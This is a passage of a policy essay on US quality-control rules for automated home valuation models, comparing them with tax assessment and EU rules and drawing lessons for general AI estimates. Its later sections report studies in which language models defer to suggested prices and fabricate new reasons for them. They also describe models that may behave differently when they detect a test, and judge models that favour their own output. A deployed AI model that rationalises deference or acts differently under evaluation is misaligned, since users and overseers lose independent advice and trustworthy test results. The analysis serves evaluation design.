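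The rule doesn't specify which kind of racial disparity to test for, and some commenters asked for standards on how to run the tests. Others said, with some justification, that small lenders couldn't run them at all. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the 3.5-point gap in errors that Zhu and colleagues found among similar homes, a lender would need about 290 homes with known sale prices in each group, assuming the size of the errors has a standard deviation of 15 points. Many community banks don't make that many mortgages in a year.

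### What the rule covers

The rule applies when someone uses an AVM to value a borrower's main home for a lending decision or for certain decisions about packaging loans for investors. It covers business loans secured by that home, and manufactured homes that legally count as personal property.

| Use of an AVM | Covered by the rule? |
|---|---|
| Approving a new mortgage | Yes |
| Changing the terms of an existing mortgage | Yes |
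| Reducing or suspending a home equity line of credit | Yes |
| Preparing an evaluation, which banks may use instead of an appraisal for some loans | Yes |
| Deciding whether to waive an appraisal (Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac) | Yes |
| Monitoring the value of homes behind existing loans | No |
| Checking a completed appraisal | No |
| Helping a licensed appraiser prepare an appraisal | No |
| Lending against a vacation home | No |

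The agencies excluded portfolio monitoring from the rule because the lender has already made its decision and a broader rule would cost more. A bank can use an untested AVM to watch its portfolio for falling prices, but the rule applies if it uses an AVM to decide whether to cut a borrower's credit line.

The exclusion for AVMs used to review appraisals is harder to defend. The agencies reason that the appraisal determines the value and the AVM only checks the appraisal. But the check is useful only if the AVM is reliable. An AVM that overvalues cheap homes may miss appraisals of those homes that are too high. Some commenters wanted the rule to cover these reviews so that lenders would detect discriminatory appraisals.

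### Lenders and their vendors

Most small lenders buy their AVM estimates from vendors, who usually keep their data and methods secret. The rule nonetheless makes the lender responsible and places no direct duty on the vendor. Several commenters objected that a community bank can't examine a vendor's model and lacks the bargaining power to demand access. One suggested that regulators supervise vendors directly as service providers to banks.

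The agencies replied that the statute applies to lenders and to firms that package mortgages, and that lenders should be able to get help from their vendors. A lender shouldn't rely only on a vendor's description of the vendor's tests, but it doesn't have to repeat them if it has a suitable way of judging whether they were good enough. Vendors may already supply much of what a lender needs. One commenter said that vendors fill out lengthy questionnaires for lenders once or twice a year.

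Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are an exception to the usual division of responsibility. When one of them uses its own AVM to decide on a waiver, it must control the quality of that model, and the lender who asked for the waiver doesn't have to.

Making every lender judge the same few vendors' models separately is inefficient. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, estimated that complying with the rule would take a small bank 180 hours and cost it about $23,000 a year, or roughly $13.6 million across the approximately 590 small banks it expected the rule to affect. A shared testing service could do part of that work once, using data on far more sales than any one bank has.

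A number of commenters proposed a standards body for AVMs and an independent nonprofit that would test the models for accuracy and racial bias. One suggested a counterpart to the professional standards for appraisers, with common definitions, minimum reporting and certifications. Another disagreed, saying that the industry already had cheap and transparent ways to test and rank models. The agencies accepted that such bodies could be useful but left it to others to create them. MISMO's proposed confidence score would provide one common measure, though someone would still have to check vendors' scores against sales.

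### The case for flexibility

Most of the roughly 50 commenters supported a flexible rule. The agencies argued that a detailed rule would soon be out of date because AVM technology changes quickly. They also argued that a large bank and a small credit union need different controls. They relied on existing guidance for the detail. They refused to exempt small lenders, noting that the statute has no exemptions, and said that flexibility would limit the cost.

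A minority of commenters wanted more specific standards. One argued that some community banks would rather have clear instructions than design their own system. Another said that borrowers deserve the same protection whether their lender is small or large, and proposed turning the appraisal guidelines into binding rules. Two suggested a compromise in which lenders would design their own controls but follow some standard requirements for testing and reporting.

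The compromise seems better than the rule the agencies adopted. Rapid change is a good reason not to prescribe how an AVM should work, but a weaker reason not to prescribe how to measure its errors. A regulator could require each lender to report its model's coverage and the share of estimates within 10 percent of later sale prices, separately for cheap and expensive homes. Those figures mean the same thing for a regression as for a neural network. Small lenders would need a shared source of test data, which is another reason for an independent tester.

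A numerical minimum for accuracy would be more difficult than a reporting requirement. If the agencies required 80 percent of estimates to be within 10 percent of the sale price, lenders might stop using AVMs where homes are hard to value, and borrowers there would pay for appraisals. Vendors could also meet the target by withholding their least certain estimates. Reporting requirements create less incentive to do either because a lender can explain a poor result.

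### Do numerical ranges help tax assessors?

Tax assessors have had numerical ranges for decades, but the evidence that these work better than rules without numbers is mixed at best. Berry found regressive assessments in most counties even after allowing for random variation in sale prices, so publishing a range is not enough to make assessments fair.

An acceptable range for a statistic also helps only with what that statistic measures. Cook County's old system appeared to meet the legal requirement for the overall level of assessments while overvaluing cheap homes, and sales chasing, which means adjusting the assessments of recently sold homes to match their sale prices, can bring an office's statistics within range without helping most owners.

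National averages can't show whether assessments would have been worse without the ranges. The ranges are voluntary unless a state enforces them, and only some states do. A fair test would compare offices' assessments before and after a state began enforcing a range, using only sales made after the offices had set their values, so that sales chasing couldn't affect the result.

One clear advantage of the ranges is that outsiders can use them to check assessments. Assessed values and sale prices are public in most places, so reporters and researchers could judge Cook County's assessments. Nobody outside a bank can check the AVMs it uses in this way, because the estimates are private and there is no agreed standard to compare them with.

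### The European approach

European Union law focuses more on what the value should represent. When an EU bank calculates how much capital it must hold against a mortgage, it has to use a prudent value for the home. This value must exclude expected price increases, and the bank must reduce it if current prices may be well above a level sustainable over the life of the loan. The result is closer to the price a careful buyer could justify than to the most probable price, so a model that predicts sale prices can't supply it directly.

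Suppose a model values a home at $300,000, and the bank judges that a sustainable value is 10 percent lower, or $270,000. A $240,000 loan is 80 percent of the model's estimate but 89 percent of the sustainable value, so the bank may have to hold more capital. The adjustment protects against drift in a way that the US rule doesn't, but it depends on someone recognizing that prices are too high.

The EU also limits when banks can rely on a model alone. Under European Banking Authority guidelines from 2020, a qualified valuer is responsible for the value when a bank makes a loan, even if the valuer uses a statistical model and doesn't visit the property. Banks can rely more heavily on models to monitor values afterward. The US rule is almost the reverse. It lets lenders use AVMs to make loans, subject to quality controls, but doesn't apply those controls to monitoring. The UK is due to apply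 its version of the same international bank standards in January 2027.

### Changes in 2026

Instead of writing detailed requirements, the agencies pointed lenders to the 2011 guidance on model risk. Less than seven months after the AVM rule took effect, bank regulators replaced that guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), they also withdrew the OCC's handbook on model risk, which the AVM rule cites.

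The guidance advises banks to compare a model's results with real outcomes, keep monitoring the model, and understand the models they buy from vendors even if they can't see the code. It also recommends "effective challenge," a review by experts who are independent of the model's developers and have enough influence to get the model changed.

But the new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators won't criticize a bank merely for failing to follow it. They can still act if poor control of a model leads to unsafe practices or a violation of law, so the AVM rule remains binding. Small banks now have less guidance on how to comply with that rule, so the 2010 appraisal guidelines, which the new document doesn't replace, have become more important.

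The new guidance also defines a model more narrowly. The AVM rule applies to "any computerized model" that values a main home, and the agencies gave the 2011 definition as an example of what "model" means. The 2026 definition excludes simple arithmetic. If a lender updates an old appraisal in a spreadsheet by multiplying it by a published price index, the lender could argue that this is only arithmetic, while a regulator could answer that the index comes from a statistical model. The guidance also excludes generative AI, but the AVM rule would apply to a lender that used generative AI to value a home.

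Changes to discrimination law may have a greater effect. Before 2026, federal regulations under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act recognized disparate impact, in which a practice that looks neutral harms one group more than others without a good enough reason. Disparate impact didn't require proof that the lender intended to discriminate, which matters for AVMs because it's hard to show that anyone intended a model to make larger errors in Black neighborhoods.

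The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed disparate impact from those regulations in a rule that took effect on July 21, 2026. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the agency adopted the rule as proposed after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule*, the CFPB argues that the statute itself, unlike the Fair Housing Act, doesn't allow claims based on effects alone. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* says the change contradicts 50 years of consistent authority and traces it to an April 2025 executive order that told agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their regulations and enforcement.

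The AVM rule's fifth requirement refers only to "applicable" laws and doesn't mention disparate impact, so its practical meaning changes when those laws do. A lender that tested its AVM for unequal errors to comply with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act now has less reason to do so. It could still face a disparate-impact claim under the Fair Housing Act, because the Supreme Court accepted such claims in 2015.

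Regulators are also pulling back from fair housing and fair lending rules. In January 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed removing its disparate-impact regulations (HUD, 2026), and it explained in a later proposal that it would leave interpretation to the courts. The regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac has repealed its fair lending rule, which required the two companies to certify that they complied with fair lending laws. Cooley's *FHFA Repeals Fair Housing and Fair Lending Rule* reports that the regulator considered the rule unnecessary because other laws already require the companies to promote access to credit in underserved markets.

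Courts could reverse some of this. On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the CFPB's rule. The National Consumer Law Center represents them and announced the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). It was the second such lawsuit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

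Some states are moving in the other direction. New Jersey adopted its own disparate-impact rule, and the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it. The association argues that the rule pushes lenders toward decisions based on race, which federal law prohibits (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). National lenders may therefore have to keep testing their AVMs for unequal effects, whatever federal regulators require. State attorneys general also share responsibility for enforcing the AVM rule.

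### Has the rule improved AVMs?

The rule itself produces no public evidence of what it has achieved. It requires lenders to keep records of their policies and procedures, but not to publish error rates. It has also been in force for only 14 months, too short a time to learn much from defaults on the affected loans.

The agencies' estimates suggest that they expected the rule to have a modest effect on banks. They estimated that about 3,700 banks and credit unions would each spend 40 hours setting up the paperwork and five hours a year on it after that. The OCC assumed that its banks would mostly confirm that their existing procedures met the first four requirements and would write new ones for the fifth. If that was right, the rule's main effect on banks should have been more testing for discrimination, which is also the part of the rule that the 2026 changes have weakened most.

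Mortgage companies that aren't banks would provide a better test, because they had no binding federal standards for AVMs before October 2025. If the rule works, errors in the estimates they use should fall more than errors in the estimates banks use for similar loans in the same places. Both groups often buy from the same vendors, so an improvement in a vendor's model would affect them equally. Any remaining difference would come mostly from how carefully the lenders choose models and reject uncertain estimates, which the rule is supposed to change. Regulators could make this comparison if they collected the estimates lenders used and matched them with later sales.

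## Which lessons apply to general AI systems that make consequential estimates?

Owners and buyers now ask chatbots what a home is worth. In a Realtor.com survey of 1,000 US adults who had recently bought or sold a home or hoped to, about 82 percent used AI tools such as ChatGPT for market information (The Real Deal, *AI rises as an expert source for real estate market insights*, 2025). NerdWallet found that 48 percent of Americans planning to buy a home within a year expected to use AI tools, and 27 percent expected to use them to estimate housing costs. Agents interviewed for RISMedia's *How Brokers Are Pivoting Pricing Conversations Amid Rise in AI-Driven Valuations* (2026) describe sellers bringing figures from ChatGPT or Claude to discussions about the asking price.

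A chatbot runs on a language model trained on a huge body of text, and it will answer almost any question. Chatbots sometimes seem to value homes well, even though nobody built them specifically for that. In *A man let ChatGPT sell his home*, Angelo (2026) reports that a Florida owner priced his home with ChatGPT and sold it for $954,800, about $100,000 more than agents had estimated. One sale is weak evidence, especially because an owner whose overpriced home sits unsold for months is unlikely to make the news.

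In another case, the broker Ryan Serhant had agreed the sale of a New York penthouse for $50 million when the buyer asked ChatGPT whether that was too much. The answer was yes, and he tried to pull out. The seller then asked ChatGPT whether $50 million was too little, and the answer was again yes. This is Serhant's own account, which Lake (2026) retells in *A ChatGPT prompt almost killed Ryan Serhant’s $50 million NYC penthouse deal*. The sale eventually went through.

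### Language models as valuers

Geerts, Reusens and colleagues (2025), in *On the Performance of LLMs for Real Estate Appraisal*, tested three language models on 1,000 homes in each of four markets. They tried twelve prompts, which differed in whether they included a market report and example sales. The prompt that performed best on average gave the model ten examples with their prices, five nearby and five with similar features. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

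| | King County, US | Flanders | Barcelona | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, GPT-4o-mini | 18.6% | 31.7% | 18.4% | 41.3% |
| Average error, using only the prices of ten such examples | 21.1% | 32.1% | 26.4% | 38.1% |
| Average error, boosted trees | 13.8% | 26.3% | 15.6% | 10.6% |
| Prices inside GPT-4o-mini's "90%" range | 36% | 26% | 40% | 1% |
| Prices inside the boosted trees' 90% range | 91% | 91% | 86% | 85% |

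In three of the markets, the language model did better than a simple average of comparable homes, so it was making some sensible adjustments. It was less accurate than the boosted trees in every market, and by far the worst in Beijing, where prices had been changing quickly. When the researchers asked which features mattered most, it usually left out location, although they had given it every home's address and coordinates.

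When the prompt included a market report and ten nearby sales, GPT-4o-mini's error in King County fell to 13.9 percent, level with the boosted trees. But this was the best of twelve prompts for that county, and the researchers seem to have picked it using the same homes on which they report the result. Someone who has to choose a prompt in advance should expect a larger error.

Most people who ask a chatbot about their home's value don't supply ten comparable sales. *GenZ* (2025) gave GPT-5 a description of each listing with the price removed and no examples, and found a typical error of 0.38 in log price. With an error of that size, a $300,000 home would be valued at about $205,000 or $439,000. Newer chatbots can search the web for comparable sales, which probably helps, but they may also find the Zestimate. The Paperless Agent, a firm that trains real estate agents, warns in *How to Handle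 a Seller Who Priced Their Home with ChatGPT* that a valuation built on Zillow's pages may just be the Zestimate in "better prose."

The price ranges are a bigger problem than the errors. GPT-4o-mini was supposed to give ranges that contained 90 percent of prices, but in King County nearly two-thirds of prices fell outside them. Its ranges there averaged about $98,000 wide, compared with $316,000 for the boosted trees. The trees' ranges came from a method that sets the width using the model's past errors, while the language model just stated a range. A lender that used the stated ranges to decide which homes need an appraisal would order far too few appraisals.

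### Anchoring on a suggested price

People's estimates tend to move toward a number they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring, and language models' estimates do too. The most detailed evidence on prices comes from *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (Cohen and Hage-Youssef, 2026), an experiment in which two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, made 350,000 recommendations for a T-shirt's launch price. Each model received the shirt's costs, competitors' prices and target market.

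The models' prices varied even without a suggestion. Across 1,000 identical requests, Claude's prices averaged $63.71 with a standard deviation of 7 percent, and GPT's averaged $56.97 with a standard deviation of 9 percent. An AVM given the same inputs twice normally returns the same number.

The researchers then mentioned a price that someone had supposedly suggested. A suggestion of $78 raised Claude's average by $6.41, or 45 percent of the way to the suggested price. A suggestion of $70 moved GPT 88 percent of the way. If the models treated homes the same way, a seller who mentioned $330,000 for a home they would otherwise value at $300,000 would get an estimate of about $313,000 from Claude and $326,000 from GPT. Absurd suggestions had much less effect. A price of $1,000 moved Claude by 48 cents and GPT by $5.55.

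Better models may not solve this problem. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites one study that found less anchoring in larger models and in those that reason before answering, and another that found stronger GPT models still anchored after being told to ignore the anchor. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes research in which confidently wrong models kept their answers despite suggestions while accurate but unsure models changed theirs, so a model that sticks to its price may still be wrong.

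### Name the quantity the decision needs

An AVM predicts a sale price, which the tax office or lender then has to adapt to its own decision. A chatbot has no fixed quantity to estimate, so if someone asks what a home is worth, it may give a likely sale price or a suggested asking price, and the two can differ by thousands of dollars.

Even a careful study can leave it unclear which target would be best. *Generative AI and Price Discrimination in the Housing Market* (Tanlamai, Khern-am-nuai and Cohen, 2026) compared GPT-4o's prices with human-set prices for 284,749 US homes. The research center GERAD's announcement of the study, *AI Reduces Price Gaps in Real Estate*, reports that GPT-4o reduced the disparity between mostly white neighborhoods and those with large minority populations by 8.7 percent. That figure seems to understate the change. In one comparison in the paper's online appendix,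 human-set prices were about 20 percent lower in the minority neighborhoods than for similar homes elsewhere, while GPT-4o's were about 13 percent lower. The gap therefore shrank by more than a third. The 8.7 percent is roughly how much the minority neighborhoods gained relative to the others.

The researchers present this as a way to ease discrimination. It could help borrowers, but if homes still sell at the old prices, a tax office using GPT-4o would overassess minority neighborhoods by almost 9 percent relative to white ones. That is close to the 9.8 percent assessment gap that Avenancio-León and Howard found for Black and Hispanic owners.

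Outside property, whether an AI system looks ready to use can depend on which measure people choose. Suppose a model drafts 100 reports that score 80 percent on average against an employer's standard, but only 10 fully meet it. An employer who plans to revise the reports can use the average, but one who wants to send them out unread needs the share that fully meet the standard.

The quantity may also need to include more than the decision. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026), an audit of language models as mortgage underwriters, gives models identical applications from neighborhoods with different racial makeups and compares both the decisions and the reasons for denial. A model could deny applicants from two neighborhoods equally often but tell one group to complete paperwork and the other to repair their credit, which takes much longer.

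### Keep the answer out of the test

An AVM that uses the asking price already has most of the answer when it is tested against the sale price. Similarly, a language model's training data may contain the answers to a test. GPT-4o's training data ran to October 2023, so it could have included the housing study's listings, which dated from August and September 2023. The researchers repeated the work on a tenth of the homes with GPT-3.5, whose training data ended in September 2021. The effect on neighborhoods was about the same size, so memorized listings don't explain it.

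Researchers in other fields take similar precautions. *No Labels, No Problem* (2025), a paper on answering questions about images, compares its method with companies' models on benchmarks released after those models. It puts the results for GPT-5 mini, which was released after the benchmarks, in an appendix.

This works only until the next model trains on the new benchmark. Property valuation has an advantage because thousands of new sale prices appear every week, and no model can have trained on them beforehand. For most other tasks, someone has to write new questions and keep them private. If the system can search the web, the tester also has to stop it from looking up the answers.

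### Expect the tested score to be gamed

Some tax offices have improved their ratio study results by adjusting the values of homes that had just sold. AI companies have a comparable incentive because they advertise benchmark scores, and they can raise those scores by training their models on questions similar to those in the benchmarks.

A model that scores well on a benchmark may still do badly on real work. Its developer may have tuned it to the kinds of questions in the benchmark, or the benchmark may leave out skills that the work requires. A tester could check which by writing new questions in the same style. If the model's score drops sharply, it had probably learned the old test. If the score holds up but the model still does badly on real work, the benchmark doesn't measure the skills the work requires.

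Language models that grade answers can favor their own output, according to research reviewed in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026). A company that uses a model to grade its models can therefore get high scores without good work. Grading by hand avoids this bias but is slow, and the review cites a study in which human graders shared some of the models' other biases, such as deference to authority.

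### Recheck when the world changes

GPT-3.5 is an example of drift in a language model. In mostly white neighborhoods, its prices were about 31 percent below the prices people set two years after its training data ended. Multiplying the model's prices by a national price index reduced the gap to 19 percent. An assessor knows the date of each valuation and can correct for it, but a chatbot's user may not know how old its information is.

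For general AI, the change that matters may be in the system itself. If a company judges a model safe mainly because it isn't capable enough to do serious harm, that judgment doesn't carry over to a more capable model, even if every safeguard stays the same.

The law may not require anyone to recheck a system. Liu notes that Colorado's 2024 AI law called for an assessment when a company deployed a system, every year after that, and within 90 days of a substantial modification. The law that replaces it in January 2027 drops the assessments. US mortgage lenders had to use credit-score models from the early 2000s until regulators approved replacements in 2022. The rule suggested earlier for assessors sets a maximum interval between audits and requires one sooner if errors diverge. It would also suit general AI if new capabilities and new tools triggered audits too.

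### Keep some outcomes free of the system's influence

Published home estimates influence the sale prices later used to test them. A similar problem arises when one AI system grades another's work. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* reports that showing a model an earlier score makes its own score less independent. The researchers set some of the earlier scores at random, so those scores contained no information about the answer being graded. If two models both give an answer a high score, their agreement is therefore weak confirmation when one of them saw the other's score. Testers can easily avoid this problem by hiding the earlier scores.

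Real decisions are harder to separate from the system's influence. A lender that rejects every applicant with a low score never learns which of them would have repaid. It could approve 100 of those applicants at random. If 20 of them default and each default costs $10,000, the lender pays $200,000 to test its model. A large bank may find that worthwhile, but a hospital can't ethically withhold treatment from random patients to test a diagnosis. Its doctors could instead write down their own diagnosis before seeing the system's, which would at least give the hospital an independent judgment for comparison.

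### Make someone answerable for overrides

Zillow and its investors still dispute why the company raised its offers, but they agree that people made the change. When someone overrides a language model's estimate, the override may not be visible. In the T-shirt experiment, Cohen and Hage-Youssef let the models recommend a price, then asked "Are you sure?" and mentioned a different one. When the suggested price was within about 20 percent of Claude's usual recommendation, Claude switched to that exact price at least 97 percent of the time. GPT-5.4 Mini switched less readily.

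Claude also changed its reasons to fit the new price. In one conversation it recommended $48 for the shirt as a competitive launch price. After hearing that an intern had suggested $160, it recommended $160 and explained that the quality of the cotton put the shirt in the luxury category. A manager who saw only the final answer would take it for independent advice, even though the number came from the intern. Repeated challenges could get Claude to recommend almost any high price. After one challenge, 13 percent of conversations ended at $160, but after up to five, 83 percent did.

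A company that uses an AI system for consequential estimates needs to keep the model's first answer, every challenge to it and the name of the person who made each challenge, so that it can later compare the first and final answers with the outcome. A signature on the final recommendation doesn't make that comparison possible. The company should remain responsible for the system, as US rules make lenders responsible for automated valuation models they buy from vendors. It should still allow some overrides, because a person may know about a defect missing from the model's data, such as a leaking roof.

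### Where the comparison fails

An AVM estimates one value for each home, and within months thousands of sales show how accurate its estimates were. General AI systems produce code, plans and legal arguments, often with no later outcome like a sale price to check them against. They may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, which an AVM cannot detect.

One could argue that these differences defeat the comparison. Every test of property valuations starts from the ratio of an estimate to a price, and a legal argument has no such ratio. Sold homes also at least resemble unsold ones, whereas a system's error rate in code is a poor guide to the quality of its medical advice. A more serious problem is that a system may behave differently when it is being tested, which more testing doesn't fix. There is some evidence for this concern, since language models have sometimes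 remarked during a test that it looked like one. Suppose a system gives harmful advice in 10 percent of real conversations but only 2 percent of tests, because it recognizes them. After 10,000 tests, the tester will report a rate of about 1.7 to 2.3 percent, a narrow range far below the true rate.

Property valuation was never as easy to check as this argument assumes. Nobody can observe market value, most homes don't sell in a given year, and published estimates can move the prices of those that do. Assessors' offices have even produced a version of the problem with tests, because sales chasing, which means adjusting the values of sold homes toward their sale prices, improves only the values that a ratio study will check. Adding more of the same sales to the study wouldn't reveal this, but using sales that the office couldn't have known about when it set the values can.

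A tester can do much the same with a general system by having people grade a random sample of real conversations afterward. Nothing in those conversations would have marked them as tests. In the example, grading 500 of them would give a rate of about 7 to 13 percent, clearly higher than the rate in the tests.

This reply is convincing for ordinary errors, but much less so for rare and severe ones. The graders have to recognize bad answers, which becomes harder as the systems take on work that few people can do. A system might also fail only when the stakes are unusually high, and a random sample would probably miss those failures. An overvalued home costs its owner a few hundred dollars a year, and the office can correct the value after an appeal, but nobody can wait for enough catastrophes to estimate how likely they are.

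The lessons apply best to systems that make many similar estimates whose accuracy can later be checked, such as forecasts of loan defaults, repair costs or product demand. They are still useful for open-ended work, though grading it takes far more work than looking up a sale price. They offer little help in deciding whether a very capable system is safe to release.
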